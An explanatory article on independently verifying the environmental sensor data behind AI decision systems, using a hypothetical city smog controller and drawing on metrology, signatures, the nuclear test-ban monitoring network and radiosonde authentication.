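# Independent verification of environmental data used by AI decision systems

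## From a physical quantity to an automated decision, and what makes a check independent

Independent verification of environmental data checks whether the measurements behind an automated system are right, using instruments, people and methods that do not depend on that system. The need has grown as AI models have moved from research into routine use. They forecast weather, estimate air pollution between monitoring stations, flag methane leaks and sometimes trigger a response without waiting for a person. Verification draws on metrology (the science of measurement), statistics and auditing. It differs from the usual test of a model on held-out data, because a held-out reading from a faulty sensor has the same fault as the readings in the training set.

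In a hypothetical city, an AI system called the city controller decides when to restrict traffic because of smog. It reads data on fine particles (PM2.5) from 40 low-cost sensors, 4 reference stations and a satellite product. PM2.5 particles are up to 2.5 micrometres across, and their concentration is measured in micrograms per cubic metre of air (µg/m³). A reference station has a more expensive instrument that regulators accept as a standard for judging others. The satellite product is a map of particle levels that an outside provider computes from satellite images. The controller uses these inputs to estimate pollution on a grid, and it restricts traffic when its estimate of the daily mean exceeds 35 µg/m³.

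We also assume that the city owns and runs both the sensors and the stations, that all 40 sensors are the same model, and that the satellite provider tunes its map using data from ground stations, including the city's four.

### The data chain

A data chain connects the air in a street to the restriction. It consists of the steps from a physical quantity through sensor, transmission, processing and model to a decision. Errors can enter at every step, and later steps often hide them.

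Sensor placement affects the data before any electronics do. PM2.5 can vary over tens of metres in a complex urban setting (deSouza et al., 2022, *Calibrating networks of low-cost air quality sensors*), so a sensor beside a bus stop and another in the courtyard behind it may give different readings that are both correct. The mistake is to treat either reading as representative of a whole grid cell.

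Inside a low-cost sensor, particles scatter light onto a photodiode, which produces voltage pulses. The device turns the pulses into particle counts by size, then converts the counts into a mass. The widely used Plantower PMS5003 does this with an algorithm that is not public, and its maker calibrates it at the factory on outdoor air from several Chinese cities, according to *Performance Assessment of Two Low-Cost PM2.5 and PM10 Monitoring Networks*. The sensor can therefore count particles correctly but report the wrong mass when the air contains a different mix of particles. PurpleAir, a popular brand of consumer monitor, puts two of these sensors in each outdoor unit. *PurpleAir Sensor Deployment Trends and Uncertainties* reports that PurpleAir monitors often read too high in humid air and wildfire smoke.

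Sensors also drift, meaning their response changes with age. *Experts and end users discuss best practices and obstacles* describes a study in which the average bias of PurpleAir units rose dramatically after 3.5 years of operation, and the units aged worse in hot and humid regions. If a city bought all its sensors in one order, they would reach that age at the same time.

Tampering need not involve the instrument. In late 2025 critics accused Delhi's government of spraying water around air-quality stations and switching stations off at pollution peaks such as the Diwali fireworks, according to The Star's *India’s capital accused of tampering with air quality readings* (2025). Officials denied that anyone could manipulate the data, according to Pandit's *India* (2025), published by the broadcaster DW. The accusation is unproven, but spraying would work against almost any monitor because it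 cleans the air at the inlet. The instrument still works correctly and a digital signature on the reading stays valid, but the number is wrong for the surrounding streets. China's new environmental code, in force since August 2026, bans altering monitoring conditions in this way, as well as cruder methods such as substituting samples and fabricating records, according to Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026). China's environment minister complained about the monitoring agencies themselves, which a city might hire to check its data.

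During transmission, messages may arrive twice or not at all. If a clock is an hour slow, the first hour of each day's pollution readings is counted in the previous day's mean.

Next, software corrects each reading for known weaknesses of the sensor, especially its sensitivity to humidity. The correction may use a national formula, such as the one the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) derived for PurpleAir units, or a model that the city fits to its own stations. A correction that works in spring may not work in August if the air is smoky.

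Gap-filling, or imputation, replaces missing readings with estimates. This is risky because sensors may fail systematically under extreme conditions, when readings matter most. Weigel, Bumberger and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *A Framework for AI-Ready Data in Earth and Environmental Science*, and ask data providers to count the gaps and either declare the filling method or leave the gaps visible. Suppose the true concentration at one site is 30 µg/m³ for eighteen hours and 60 µg/m³ for six smoky hours, giving a daily mean of 37.5 µg/m³. If the sensor drops out during the smoke and the software fills the gap with the average of the other hours, the calculated mean is 30 µg/m³, and a day that called for a restriction appears not to need one.

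The model then turns readings into a grid, using relationships it learned from past data. Those relationships can change with the season or the city's traffic, and the past data may have contained faults. After reviewing 27 studies, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) suggest in *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* that faults at the source can become part of the training baseline, where monitoring during operation has trouble finding them. In one simulation they cover of a hydraulic system, gradual sensor drift cut a model's recall (the share of true cases it catches) from 91.1% to 78.3% over successive rounds of training. The same mechanism plausibly applies to city air, though the size of the drop does not transfer.

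At the end of the chain, the controller compares its estimate with 35 and acts. Its action changes the traffic, which changes the air the controller measures next.

Organisations tend to split this chain among teams. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 practitioners, over half of them in automotive and safety-critical AI. The practitioners said that teams own individual sources, models or checks but no role owns the whole chain, so a defect can pass through several stages that each look correct. A verifier can therefore receive a clean report from every team even when the result is wrong.

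### Where measurement turns into prediction

By the time a number reaches the controller's grid, how much of it comes from a sensor? Diez, Bannan and colleagues (2025), in *A framework for advancing independent air quality sensor measurements*, offer a way to answer. They set five minimum criteria for an "independent sensor measurement":

- The raw signal of the sensing element for that pollutant mainly determines the output.
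- Corrections address only demonstrated artefacts of the measuring method, such as the effect of humidity on scattered light.
- The data for those corrections come from the same moment as the reading.
- All the data come from inside the sensor system.
- The makers developed the calibration model without environmental data from the place of use.

They use these criteria to build a scale of processing levels, with separate boundaries for where independence ends and where measurement ends. The right-hand column applies the scale to the city controller.

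| Level | What it contains | Example in the city |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Raw electrical signal | Pulses from the photodiode |
| 1 | Pollutant signal converted to a concentration, no compensation | Factory reading, if the unpublished algorithm uses only the particle signal |
| 2A | Adds corrections from the unit's own sensors | Reading adjusted with on-board humidity and a formula from elsewhere |
| | *Independence ends here* | |
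| 2B | Correction model built or retrained on local data | Reading adjusted by a model that the city fitted to its four stations |
| 2C | Correction uses outside data | Reading adjusted with humidity from the airport |
| | *Measurement ends here* | |
| 3 | Inputs unrelated to the measuring method | Estimate that leans on traffic counts |
| 4 | Continuous map | The controller's grid |

The levels describe processing rather than accuracy, so a level 4 map may well be closer to the truth than a level 1 reading. But the level does affect how much agreement with other measurements counts as evidence. As Diez and colleagues point out, retraining on local reference data biases a sensor's output toward those data. When a level 2B reading matches the city's stations, much of the match therefore comes from the fitting.

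Simple zero and span adjustments (shifting or scaling all readings by a fixed amount) do not move a product up the scale, as long as the user applies them openly and outside the device. The scale's first criterion needs a threshold for "mainly", but Diez and colleagues leave the figure to future standards and mention 70% only as an example. A vendor whose product is close to the threshold could therefore argue for either classification.

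Their meaning of "independent" is also narrower than the one in "independent check". It means that a reading does not depend on other data at the site. A level 2A reading from a sensor that the city owns, placed and maintains is therefore an independent sensor measurement, but it is a poor check on the city.

### Calibration, verification, audit, provenance

People use the terms "calibration" and "adjustment" loosely, which causes problems in contracts. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology [JCGM], 2012) defines calibration as a two-step operation. The first step relates an instrument's indications to the known values of measurement standards, with the uncertainties of both. The second uses that relation to turn later indications into measurement results. Turning a screw until the display looks right is adjustment, not calibration.

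A measurement result has metrological traceability if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations links the instrument to a recognised standard. Each calibration adds uncertainty. JCGM warns that traceability does not ensure that the uncertainty is small enough for a given purpose, or that nobody made a mistake. A traceable monitor can also be badly placed, for example beside a bakery's exhaust, where its readings would reflect the bakery's emissions rather than the surrounding air.

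The same vocabulary defines verification as the "provision of objective evidence that a given item fulfils specified requirements". Someone must therefore have written the requirements down. A calibrated sensor can fail verification if its known error is too large for the job.

The US federal rules on air monitoring, in the eCFR (the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations), describe one type of audit, the performance evaluation, in which auditors independently collect quantitative data to judge an analyst, an instrument or a laboratory. Other audits examine procedures and records. An audit of the city controller limited to the city's own logs would be of this second kind, and it could not reveal a difference between the logs and the air.

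Provenance is the record of which device produced a reading, when and where, and what happened to the reading afterwards. Engineers sometimes also call this "traceability", so JCGM prefers the full term "metrological traceability" wherever confusion is possible. A reading may have a complete provenance record but lack metrological traceability because nobody ever calibrated the sensor.

### Five respects in which a check can be independent

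A check is independent when its errors and incentives do not depend on the system it examines. In practice, a check is usually independent in only some respects. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a US National Research Council committee report on space shuttle software published by National Academies Press, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. It found that the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center had managerial independence, because it reported to the centre's director and not to the shuttle programme, but lacked financial independence, because part of its money came from that programme. NASA's software handbook still uses these three categories, but calls the third "cost".

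Environmental data call for a slightly longer list, because two instruments can share a fault that no organisation chart would reveal. Five respects cover most cases:

- Instrument: the check uses a different device, and preferably a different calibration standard.
- Operator: other people place, run and maintain it.
- Payer: the money comes from someone with no stake in the answer.
- Training data: neither the check nor the system learned from the other's readings, or from a common set.
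- Physical principle: the check relies on a different physical effect, for instance weighing particles instead of measuring the light they scatter.

A check can be more or less independent in each of these respects. For PM2.5 monitors, the US rules in the eCFR require an audit of air flow twice a year, preferably by a trained technician other than the routine operator. The auditor must use a different flow standard from the one used to calibrate the monitor. But both standards may be traceable to the same primary standard, in which case the audit would not detect an error in it.

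The table rates four sources for checking the city controller. The last is a sampler that a university brings in under a city contract. It collects particles on a filter for weighing, as the city's stations do in this example.

| Source | Instrument | Operator | Payer | Training data | Physical principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents' own sensors, same model as the city's | Independent | Independent | Independent | Dependent: same factory calibration | Dependent: same light scattering |
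| The city's reference stations | Independent | Dependent | Dependent | Dependent: the controller learned from them | Independent |
| Satellite product | Independent | Independent | Independent | Dependent: tuned to the four stations | Partly: also infers particles from light |
| University filter sampler under city contract | Independent | Independent | Dependent | Independent | Independent |

No row is independent in every respect. The satellite product looks strongest organisationally because a separate body runs and funds it, but its agreement with the four stations proves little because the provider tuned it to them. The university sampler uses sound physics, but the party under examination pays for it.

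More separation is not always better. The US Air Force told the shuttle committee that the farther a checking team is from the developers, the longer its findings take to reach them. For a controller that makes decisions every day, an accurate finding that arrived six months late would leave half a year of wrong restrictions uncorrected. The committee also accepted shared tools where separate ones were impractical, provided the checkers first tested those tools for errors they might mask. A city that can afford only one calibration laboratory could reasonably share it on the same condition.

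### Shared error, and why forty sensors may count as three

The more error forty sensors have in common, the less their agreement shows that a reading is correct. Buying a different brand may not remove this shared error, because most consumer-grade particle monitors use one of only a few makes and models of optical sensor, according to *Practical Guidance for Using PurpleAir Particle Monitors*.

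The loss has a simple formula. Let n sensors each have a random error with the same variance σ², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. As *ENGRAM* (2026) sets out in a derivation for a quite different purpose, video modelling, the variance of their average is

σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)r).

If the errors were unrelated, r would be zero and the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the real variance equal to σ² divided by an "effective" number of sensors gives

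effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For the city controller, n = 40 and r = 0.3, so the denominator is 1 + 39 × 0.3 = 12.7. Dividing 40 by 12.7 gives about 3.1, so the forty sensors are equivalent to about three independent ones.

Adding more sensors barely helps. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, which here is 3.3, and eighty sensors would be equivalent to only 3.2 independent ones. Even a weak correlation sets a low limit. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) notes that at r = 0.1 the limit is about ten, whether there are a hundred observations or a thousand, and that a reader who sees only the count cannot notice the limit. If each sensor's error has a standard deviation of 5 µg/m³, the average of forty sensors would have a standard error of 0.8 µg/m³ with uncorrelated errors and 2.8 µg/m³ with r = 0.3.

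In the formula, r is the correlation between the sensors' errors, not between their readings. Two sensors on the same wall will track each other closely because both measure the same air, even if their errors are unrelated. Estimating r requires some idea of the true values, for example from running the sensors beside a reference station for a while. The formula also assumes that errors average out to zero over time. If every unit reads 4 µg/m³ too high all year, their average will also be 4 µg/m³ too high, and the effective number won't reveal it.

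Votes also behave differently from averages. A city might count how many of its sensors exceed 35 and go with the majority. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026), which treats the denominator above as the "design effect" from survey statistics, works through a case in which all voters copy one common signal with a fixed probability and otherwise vote independently. Extra voters keep sharpening the majority's response when the votes are independent, so the 1/r ceiling does not limit the gain. This case may be more realistic for air sensors. Their errors could be nearly unrelated on most days, but all forty could err together on a humid or smoky day. A moderate average r would then hide the fact that the network is very good on ordinary days and little better than a single sensor on the days when the controller is most likely to act.

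In the framework of Diez and colleagues, an independent measurement applies one fixed model to all identical units. This keeps the readings independent of the local stations, but every unit shares the model's mistakes. Retraining the model on those stations can remove some of these mistakes, but the stations can then no longer serve as a separate check on the sensors. A city may lose little accuracy by not retraining. *Validation of PurpleAir PM2.5 Sensors in Temperate Urban Environments* (Sylvester, Hauenstein and Shakya, 2026) compared nationwide and locally derived corrections in Philadelphia and found that a nationwide one was the most accurate, with a typical error of 1.6 µg/m³ and an average bias of 0.1. That result comes from one city with a moderate climate. A city that does retrain could hold back one of its four stations for checking.

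### Which claim, to what tolerance, against whose interest

"Is the data right?" is too vague to check, because the controller's output rests on several claims: that a certain sensor reported 41 µg/m³ at three o'clock, that the air at its inlet held that much, that the daily mean over an area exceeded 35 µg/m³, and that a restriction was therefore due. Evidence for one claim is often presented as evidence for the next. A log file can support the first claim, but checking the second requires a better instrument within a few metres of the sensor, and checking the third requires measurements at places where the city has no sensor.

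How much error is tolerable depends on how people intend to use the result. JCGM calls the upper limit they set for this purpose the target measurement uncertainty. An error of 5 does not affect the restriction when the true daily mean is 70, but it can change the decision when the mean is 34. With the standard error of 2.8 from the example above, a 95% interval extends about 5.5 µg/m³ either way, so a sensor average between roughly 29.5 and 40.5 is not enough to determine whether the limit of 35 was passed. Someone who treated the forty sensors' errors as independent would put that range at 33.5 to 36.5 and trust many decisions that need further checking. The US rules in the eCFR also focus checks near the limit. Half of the PM2.5 monitors that agencies place beside others for quality control should go to sites within 20% of a legal limit, which for a limit of 35 means 28 to 42.

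The errors a checker should look for depend on who gains from them. A city that dislikes restricting traffic gains from low readings, and so do delivery firms. A residents' group that campaigns for quieter streets gains from high readings and may hang its sensors over the worst junction, so its independence from the city does not make it neutral. Drivers complain about a needless restriction the same morning, but a missed one goes unnoticed unless somebody else measured the air. If the concern is that the city prefers low readings, the check should focus on days with readings just under 35, using an instrument and a budget that the city does not control.

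## Establishing where a reading came from

Suppose a city controller's log shows a reading of 41 µg/m³ from sensor 17 at three o'clock. To rely on that reading, a verifier needs both its metrological traceability (a documented chain of calibrations linking the sensor to a reference standard) and its provenance (a record of where the reading came from and how it was handled). Digital signatures can protect the provenance record, but they cannot make up for a missing calibration.

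### Metrological traceability in practice

The chain of calibrations is easy to follow for a filter sampler, which measures concentration as the mass a filter gains divided by the volume of air drawn through it. At a typical flow of 16.7 litres per minute, a day's sample is about 24 m³, so a filter that gains 840 µg gives 35 µg/m³. Both the mass and the volume must be traceable through calibrations. The laboratory checks its balance against reference weights, which a calibration laboratory has compared with better ones, and so on up to a national standard. The station's operator checks the flow with a portable meter calibrated through a similar chain. If the true flow is 4% below the displayed one, the sampler drew only 23 m³ and the concentration was about 36.5 µg/m³. The city would then record the day as exactly at its limit of 35 µg/m³, even though the air had exceeded it.

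If the errors of the links in the calibration chain are unrelated, the combined standard uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squares of their standard uncertainties. With 0.2% from the national institute, 0.5% from the meter's calibration and 1.5% from the check at the station, the total is √(0.2² + 0.5² + 1.5²) = 1.6%. Nearly all of this comes from the check at the station, so a more accurate calibration of the meter would barely reduce the total. A verifier should ask for a dated certificate and an uncertainty for every link, and examine the last link most closely.

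That last link is difficult even for a well-funded network. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs hundreds of stations that watch for nuclear explosions, and has worked with the International Bureau of Weights and Measures under an arrangement signed in 2021. Yet CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes an expert session that found key technical gaps in calibrating instruments on site and in tracing their measurements to international units. CTBTO is still developing quality assurance roadmaps for its seismic and infrasound (very low-frequency sound) instruments, though its work on signatures is much further along.

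### One reading, from sensor to verified record

Suppose the city fits each sensor with a security chip, a small processor that can use a secret number without releasing it. At installation the chip generates two linked numbers, a private key that stays inside and a public key that anyone may have. A certificate authority confirms that the public key came from sensor 17 and issues a certificate, which is a signed statement linking the key to that sensor for a fixed period. The three o'clock reading then goes through these steps:

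1. The sensor composes a message with its identity, the value 41, the time, a running counter, its software version and the state of a switch that trips if anyone opens the case.
2. A hash function such as SHA-256 reduces the message to a 256-bit digest. Changing 41 to 31 would produce a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two messages with the same one.
3. The chip uses the private key to compute a signature from the digest, and the sensor sends the message and signature together.
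4. The receiver recomputes the digest and tests the signature with the public key.
5. The receiver confirms that the certificate is in date and absent from the revocation list, where the authority records certificates it has withdrawn, for example after a theft.
6. The receiver checks that the counter has gone up and the time is plausible. Otherwise an attacker could resend a message from a cleaner day, whose signature would still be valid.
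7. The receiver stores the message, signature, certificate and revocation list, so that an auditor can repeat the check years later.

A common signature algorithm, ECDSA, works with points on an elliptic curve. G is a public starting point and n is the number of times one must add G to itself to get back to zero. The private key is a random number d, and the public key is the point Q = dG. Computing Q from d is easy, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover d from Q in a feasible time. To sign a digest h, the chip picks a fresh random number k, takes r from the horizontal coordinate of kG, and computes

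s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n.

The signature is the pair (r, s). The receiver computes the point s⁻¹hG + s⁻¹rQ, which equals kG if the signature is genuine, and compares the point's x-coordinate with r.

The number k is a weak point in cheap devices. If a chip uses the same k for two messages, anyone can subtract one equation from the other, solve for k and then calculate the private key. A sensor whose random number generator restarts in the same state after each power cut could expose its key this way. Some versions of the algorithm avoid this reuse by computing k from the message and the private key.

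The time in a signed message is only as accurate as the sensor's clock. The city can add outside evidence by sending a digest of each day's records to a timestamping service. The timestamp shows that the records existed by then and were not written later, but it doesn't show that a reading is fresh. To check freshness, the receiver can send the sensor a random number and require it in the next signed message.

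Remote attestation applies the same tools to the device's software. As the device starts, each program hashes the next one before running it, and the chip accumulates the results in a protected register. The receiver sends a random number, the chip signs it together with the register's value, and the receiver compares that value with the one expected for the approved software. A match shows that the device started with the approved programs, but they may contain bugs, and an attacker may have altered them in memory since startup.

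In low-cost particle sensors, the optical module has its own processor and passes finished readings to the main board. If the security chip sits on the main board, attestation does not cover the module's program. Someone could also replace the module with a small computer that always reports 12 µg/m³, and the chip would sign every false reading.

### What a valid signature proves

If the private key has stayed in the chip and the clock is right, a valid signature proves that the device produced the message at the recorded time and that nobody has altered it since. If the key has leaked, the signature proves only that someone with the key signed the message. The table shows what this means for sensor 17.

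| Claim | Does a valid signature support it? | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor 17 reported exactly 41 µg/m³ | Yes, if the key is safe | Inspection of the chip and its connection to the optical module |
| It did so at three o'clock | Only if the clock is right | Outside timestamp and a fresh random number |
| The record has no missing readings | No | Unbroken counter |
| The sensor was at its registered site | No | Site visit |
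| The sensor was calibrated | No | Calibration certificates and a comparison with a reference |
| The air around it was undisturbed | No | Site visit and other measurements nearby |

### The nuclear test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. States began signing it in 1996 and it has not entered into force, but its monitoring network already operates provisionally. The plan is for 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, and the treaty's organization, CTBTO, had certified 293 stations by the end of 2025. The stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and infrasound in the air, and collect radioactive particles and gases. The data go to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which shares them with the signatory states.

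A monitoring station may be in a country that later wants to hide a nuclear test, so other states need to be able to check its data themselves without being able to forge it. With a shared secret key, anyone able to check a message could also fabricate one. Public-key signatures avoid this problem, and a Sandia National Laboratories report, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), recommended them for monitoring among many states. Draelos's *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996) called for signed commands, tamper protection for the sensors and a short-term archive of the data.

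*Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)*, a 2014 slide deck from Sandia National Laboratories, describes the resulting system. A security token at the station generates the key pair. The operator uploads the public key to a certificate authority through a secure portal, and the certificates go into a directory that the data centres can consult. The station divides its continuous recording into blocks, called data frames, and attaches signatures to them. The data centre in Vienna and the national data centres both check the signatures, and the Vienna centre does not use data with failed signatures to detect events.

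The equipment is kept in a locked vault, cabinet or building with an intrusion switch. Seismic and acoustic stations report the state of the switch in their data stream, while radionuclide stations send a message when it changes. Guralp Systems' *CD1.1 User Manual* describes how this works in the company's digitisers, which turn an instrument's voltage into numbers. The digitiser fills a status field in each block of data from its anti-tamper lines and its temperature and voltage monitors. A hardware unit can then sign a hash of the block, so that an intruder who opened the vault could not erase the alarm from a signed block without invalidating the signature.

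Stations also check signatures on the commands they receive, including orders to calibrate an instrument, measure a detector's background or change keys. Otherwise, someone could forge a calibration order to interrupt normal recording at a time of their choosing.

People do much of the work in such a system. Crawford and Chadwick, in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, describe an unnamed worldwide monitoring body that closely resembles the test-ban network. On-site observers watched each key pair being generated and sent the public key to a management centre in messages they had signed. At least m of n authorised officers there had to approve the key before the authority issued a certificate, so no single official could introduce a false station key. A revocation could reach a station late, which could let someone who had lost their authority still command it. To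 guard against this, the designers wanted a second person to issue the same command, but they had not yet built that feature. When Crawford and Chadwick wrote, in about 2003, only a quarter to a third of sites were sending signed data. Users who did not understand the system well tended to find its burdens excessive.

The stations' cryptography became outdated before the stations did. In a 2019 CTBTO conference poster, *Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software*, Miljanovic, Marty and colleagues explain that the original hash function, SHA-1, and 1,024-bit keys no longer gave enough protection, so the organisation began moving to ECDSA. The maker of its preferred security token, which cost more than €1,000, had meanwhile announced the end of the product line, and the replacement cost €56. The poster also describes managing keys and certificates as a frequent source of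 problems when setting up stations.

The cryptographic key system is still in use. CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, a course scheduled for April 2026, covers generating key pairs, requesting certificates and installing them on specific models of digitiser. The rule on failed signatures and the details of the intrusion switches come from the 2014 slides and may have changed. The quality of incoming data has become more important since 2025, when the treaty's technical working group approved NET-VISA, a machine-learning system that combines signals from many stations into events, as the starting point for analysts' reviews. False data that passed the signature check could affect an automated result before any analyst saw it.

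### Why the network also compares stations

Sandia National Laboratories describes the network's approach as "two-factor". It combines signatures and physical security with geophysical analysis, which means watching each station's background for sudden changes and comparing its signals with other stations'.

Signatures cannot reveal tampering that happens before the data is signed. Someone could run heavy machinery beside a seismometer to drown out a distant explosion, or disconnect it and feed the digitiser a recording of a quiet day. The hardware would sign the result in both cases. But an explosion also sends waves to other stations, and they arrive at times that depend on the distance and the rock in between. A station that shows no sign of a large event recorded by its neighbours looks suspicious. *Putting the CTBT into practice* also notes that overlapping coverage gives further assurance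 against tampering to hide an event. The comparison is weakest for small explosions, which only the nearest station may record, so the physical security of that station matters most in those cases.

The city can adopt the signatures more easily than the comparison between sensors, because PM2.5 may differ between two neighbouring streets for ordinary reasons. A disagreement between two sensors is therefore weaker evidence of tampering than a missing seismic wave.

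Excluding data with failed signatures can also discard good readings. An expired certificate can cause a working instrument's data to be rejected, and a saboteur can block a station's data by corrupting its signatures without forging any. The gap will be visible, but it may have an innocent cause. The network's communication links were available 96.6% of the time in 2025, against a target of 99.5%, and CTBTO attributes most of the shortfall to long power cuts and maintenance at certain sites. The city should keep rejected readings out of the controller but store them for investigation, and treat a run of failures as a fault that someone must explain.

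### Weather balloons and the case for a lighter scheme

Weather balloons carry radiosondes, small instrument packages that transmit temperature, pressure, humidity and wind data to a ground station. According to *Radiosonde message authentication*, a 2025 technical paper by the manufacturer Vaisala, more than 800 sites launch over 400,000 radiosondes a year. Their messages have historically had no protection against forgery. The messages carry checksums, which reveal transmission errors, but anyone who knows the format can change a wind speed and compute a new checksum to match. In 2023, the security researcher Paz Hameiri captured, altered and retransmitted messages in real time, which changed the data on the ground station's display and on weather websites. He said his equipment cost under $100 and had a range of up to 100 km.

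Vaisala rejects encryption because it would shut out the radio amateurs who receive the data and recover fallen radiosondes. It recommends a message authentication code called HMAC. Before each launch, the ground station generates a random secret key K and loads it into the radiosonde. For every message M, the radiosonde computes

code = H(K₁ ‖ H(K₂ ‖ M)),

where H is the hash function, K₁ and K₂ are the key combined with two fixed patterns, and ‖ means joining two strings. The ground station does the same calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. It discards the key after the flight. The full code takes 32 bytes, but Vaisala says it can be cut to 8. A random guess at an 8-byte code would succeed about once in 18 billion billion attempts. The message still needs a counter or time, or an attacker could replay an earlier one from the same flight.

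Vaisala also considers Ed25519, a public-key signature scheme that would let several ground stations, and even outsiders, check the messages. Vaisala objects that a signature takes 64 bytes, that signing needs more computing power, and that strangers who find fallen radiosondes might extract the private key. For the last objection, Vaisala assumes that a ground station uses one key pair for months or a year, so a key from a fallen radiosonde could help forge messages from later flights. A new key pair for each flight would remove most of that danger, although the station would then have to publish a new public key every time. Vaisala also has a commercial interest in a remedy that needs little change to its products.

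The lighter scheme still suits the problem Vaisala describes, an outsider with a transmitter. It does not protect against the weather service, because the ground station holds the secret key and could invent the readings for a whole flight. Forecasters may accept that risk, but the test-ban network could not, because its members may distrust the party running the station. The city controller's situation is closer to the test-ban network's if the public suspects the city of preferring low readings.

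### Keeping records verifiable when readings go missing

Signing every reading is simple but uses more power and bandwidth. Sensors can instead link readings in a chain, where each reading contains the digest of the one before, and sign only occasional checkpoints. If one reading is lost, the earlier ones back to the previous checkpoint can no longer be verified through the chain. If a network loses 5% of its readings at random, a reading fifty steps before the next checkpoint has only about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of an unbroken link to it.

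In *Proof of Authenticity of General IoT Information with Tamper-Evident Sensors and Blockchain*, Saito (2025) reduces this problem by adding a second link, so that each reading contains the digests of the previous reading and the one *a* steps back. With *a* = 3, the chain can jump over two consecutive losses. Saito simulated 10,000 readings with up to half of them lost. More frequent checkpoints and larger values of *a* both kept more readings verifiable, but with a checkpoint every 100 readings, raising *a* beyond around 10 brought little further benefit. Scattered losses can still break the chain. If readings 11, 13 and 15 are lost with *a* = 3, readings 14 and 16 contain only the digests of lost readings, so no later checkpoint can verify reading 12 or anything before it. The simulation also treated losses as random, whereas a failing radio link tends to lose readings in bursts.

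Saito's sensors send evidence for the checkpoints to a separate service, which combines many digests in a Merkle tree. The service hashes the digests in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one digest, the root, remains. It records the root on a public blockchain. Anyone can later use a few digests to prove that an item was in the tree. For 960 items, such as a day of hourly readings from forty sensors, the proof needs ten digests, or 320 bytes. The city could instead send the root to an outside auditor every day, but the public would have to trust the auditor to keep it.

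The design assumes that the sensors are tamper-evident, so anyone can detect interference with them. Saito states that the method verifies the data a device reports, not how the device behaves. He suggests deriving each sensor's key from tiny physical variations in its hardware, which are hard to copy. That would help against cloned devices, but not against smoke or water at the inlet.

### Satellite products

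Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme, already runs a traceability service for products from its Sentinel satellites. ESA's *Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem Traceability Service ICD* (2024) sets out how it works. A data producer computes a product's digest with the BLAKE3 hash function and registers it in a signed record called a trace. Further traces record when an archive copies or deletes the product, or when someone marks it obsolete. Anyone can check a downloaded file without logging in. The Copernicus platform published more than 34 million new Sentinel products in 2024, and Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem's *Annual report 2024* (2025) describes registration in the service as a standard step after storage.

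A trace can also list the products used to make a new one. If ESA discovers a calibration fault and marks an image obsolete, users can find the maps that depend on it. The city would benefit only if its satellite provider registered the particle map and listed the inputs. Even then, a matching digest would show only that the city had the file the provider registered, and the map could still be wrong.

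### Cost, power and control of the keys

At the prices in the CTBTO poster, security tokens for forty sensors would cost €2,240 with the cheaper model and over €40,000 with the older one. Bandwidth may be a tighter limit than cost. One 64-byte signature a minute adds about 92 kilobytes a day, which is trivial over Wi-Fi. But battery-powered sensors often use long-range radio systems such as LoRaWAN. In Europe, LoRaWAN's slowest setting allows only 51 bytes of data per message, too few for the signature.

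A mixed scheme can work within that limit. For on-site inspections under the test-ban treaty, Mukhortova and Afonin's *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data* recommends HMAC for high-volume data and digital signatures for critical evidence. In the city, each sensor could attach an 8-byte HMAC code to every message, then sign one digest of the day's readings and send that signature in two parts. The controller could use the codes to reject forged messages at once. The city knows the HMAC keys and could forge codes for readings it changed later, but an outsider could detect those changes by checking the daily signature. Each sensor would need to store a few days of readings to resend any that went missing.

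That protection fails if the city alone controls the certificate authority. The city could then issue a second certificate for sensor 17, tied to a key the city holds, and sign any readings it liked. The m-of-n approach is a modest remedy that requires both the city and an outside auditor to approve every new certificate and has the auditor keep a copy of the certificate list.

Sensors that will stay in the field for a decade also need to be able to switch signature algorithms. A large quantum computer could break both ECDSA and Ed25519, though HMAC would remain secure. Replacement signature schemes have been available as US standards since 2024, and the internet company Cloudflare aims to be fully protected by 2029, according to its *ML-DSA will have to do*. ML-DSA is one of these schemes, but even its smallest standard version has signatures of 2,420 bytes, almost forty times the size of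 Ed25519's. *Assessment of Cryptographic Approaches for Quantum-Resistant Galileo OSNMA* finds that signature and key size are also the main barrier to protecting Europe's satellite navigation messages, which many devices use to set their clocks, from quantum attacks. The city should therefore buy sensors that accept new signing software, and timestamp its old records before anyone can forge their signatures.

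## Testing instruments and predictive models against a reference

A signature can show that sensor 17 reported 41 µg/m³, but only a better measurement can show whether the air held that much. Regulators have long checked instruments on smokestacks against better measurements. Many power stations and factories run a continuous emission monitor, which draws gas from the stack and analyses it around the clock. To test the monitor, a team uses its own equipment to measure the same gas by a reference method, a procedure that the regulator prescribes in detail. The same comparison works for a model that predicts emissions and for a sensor on a lamp post.

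### The relative accuracy test

In each run of the US procedure, the team moves a probe to at least three points across the stack, since the gas may not have mixed evenly, and samples for seven minutes at each. It then averages its own measurements and the monitor's output over the same 21 minutes. Both averages must be for wet gas, or both for dried gas. If the stack gas is 10% water vapour, 108 parts per million (ppm) in the wet gas is the same as 120 ppm in dried gas, so a team that overlooked the difference would find an error of 12 ppm in a perfectly accurate monitor.

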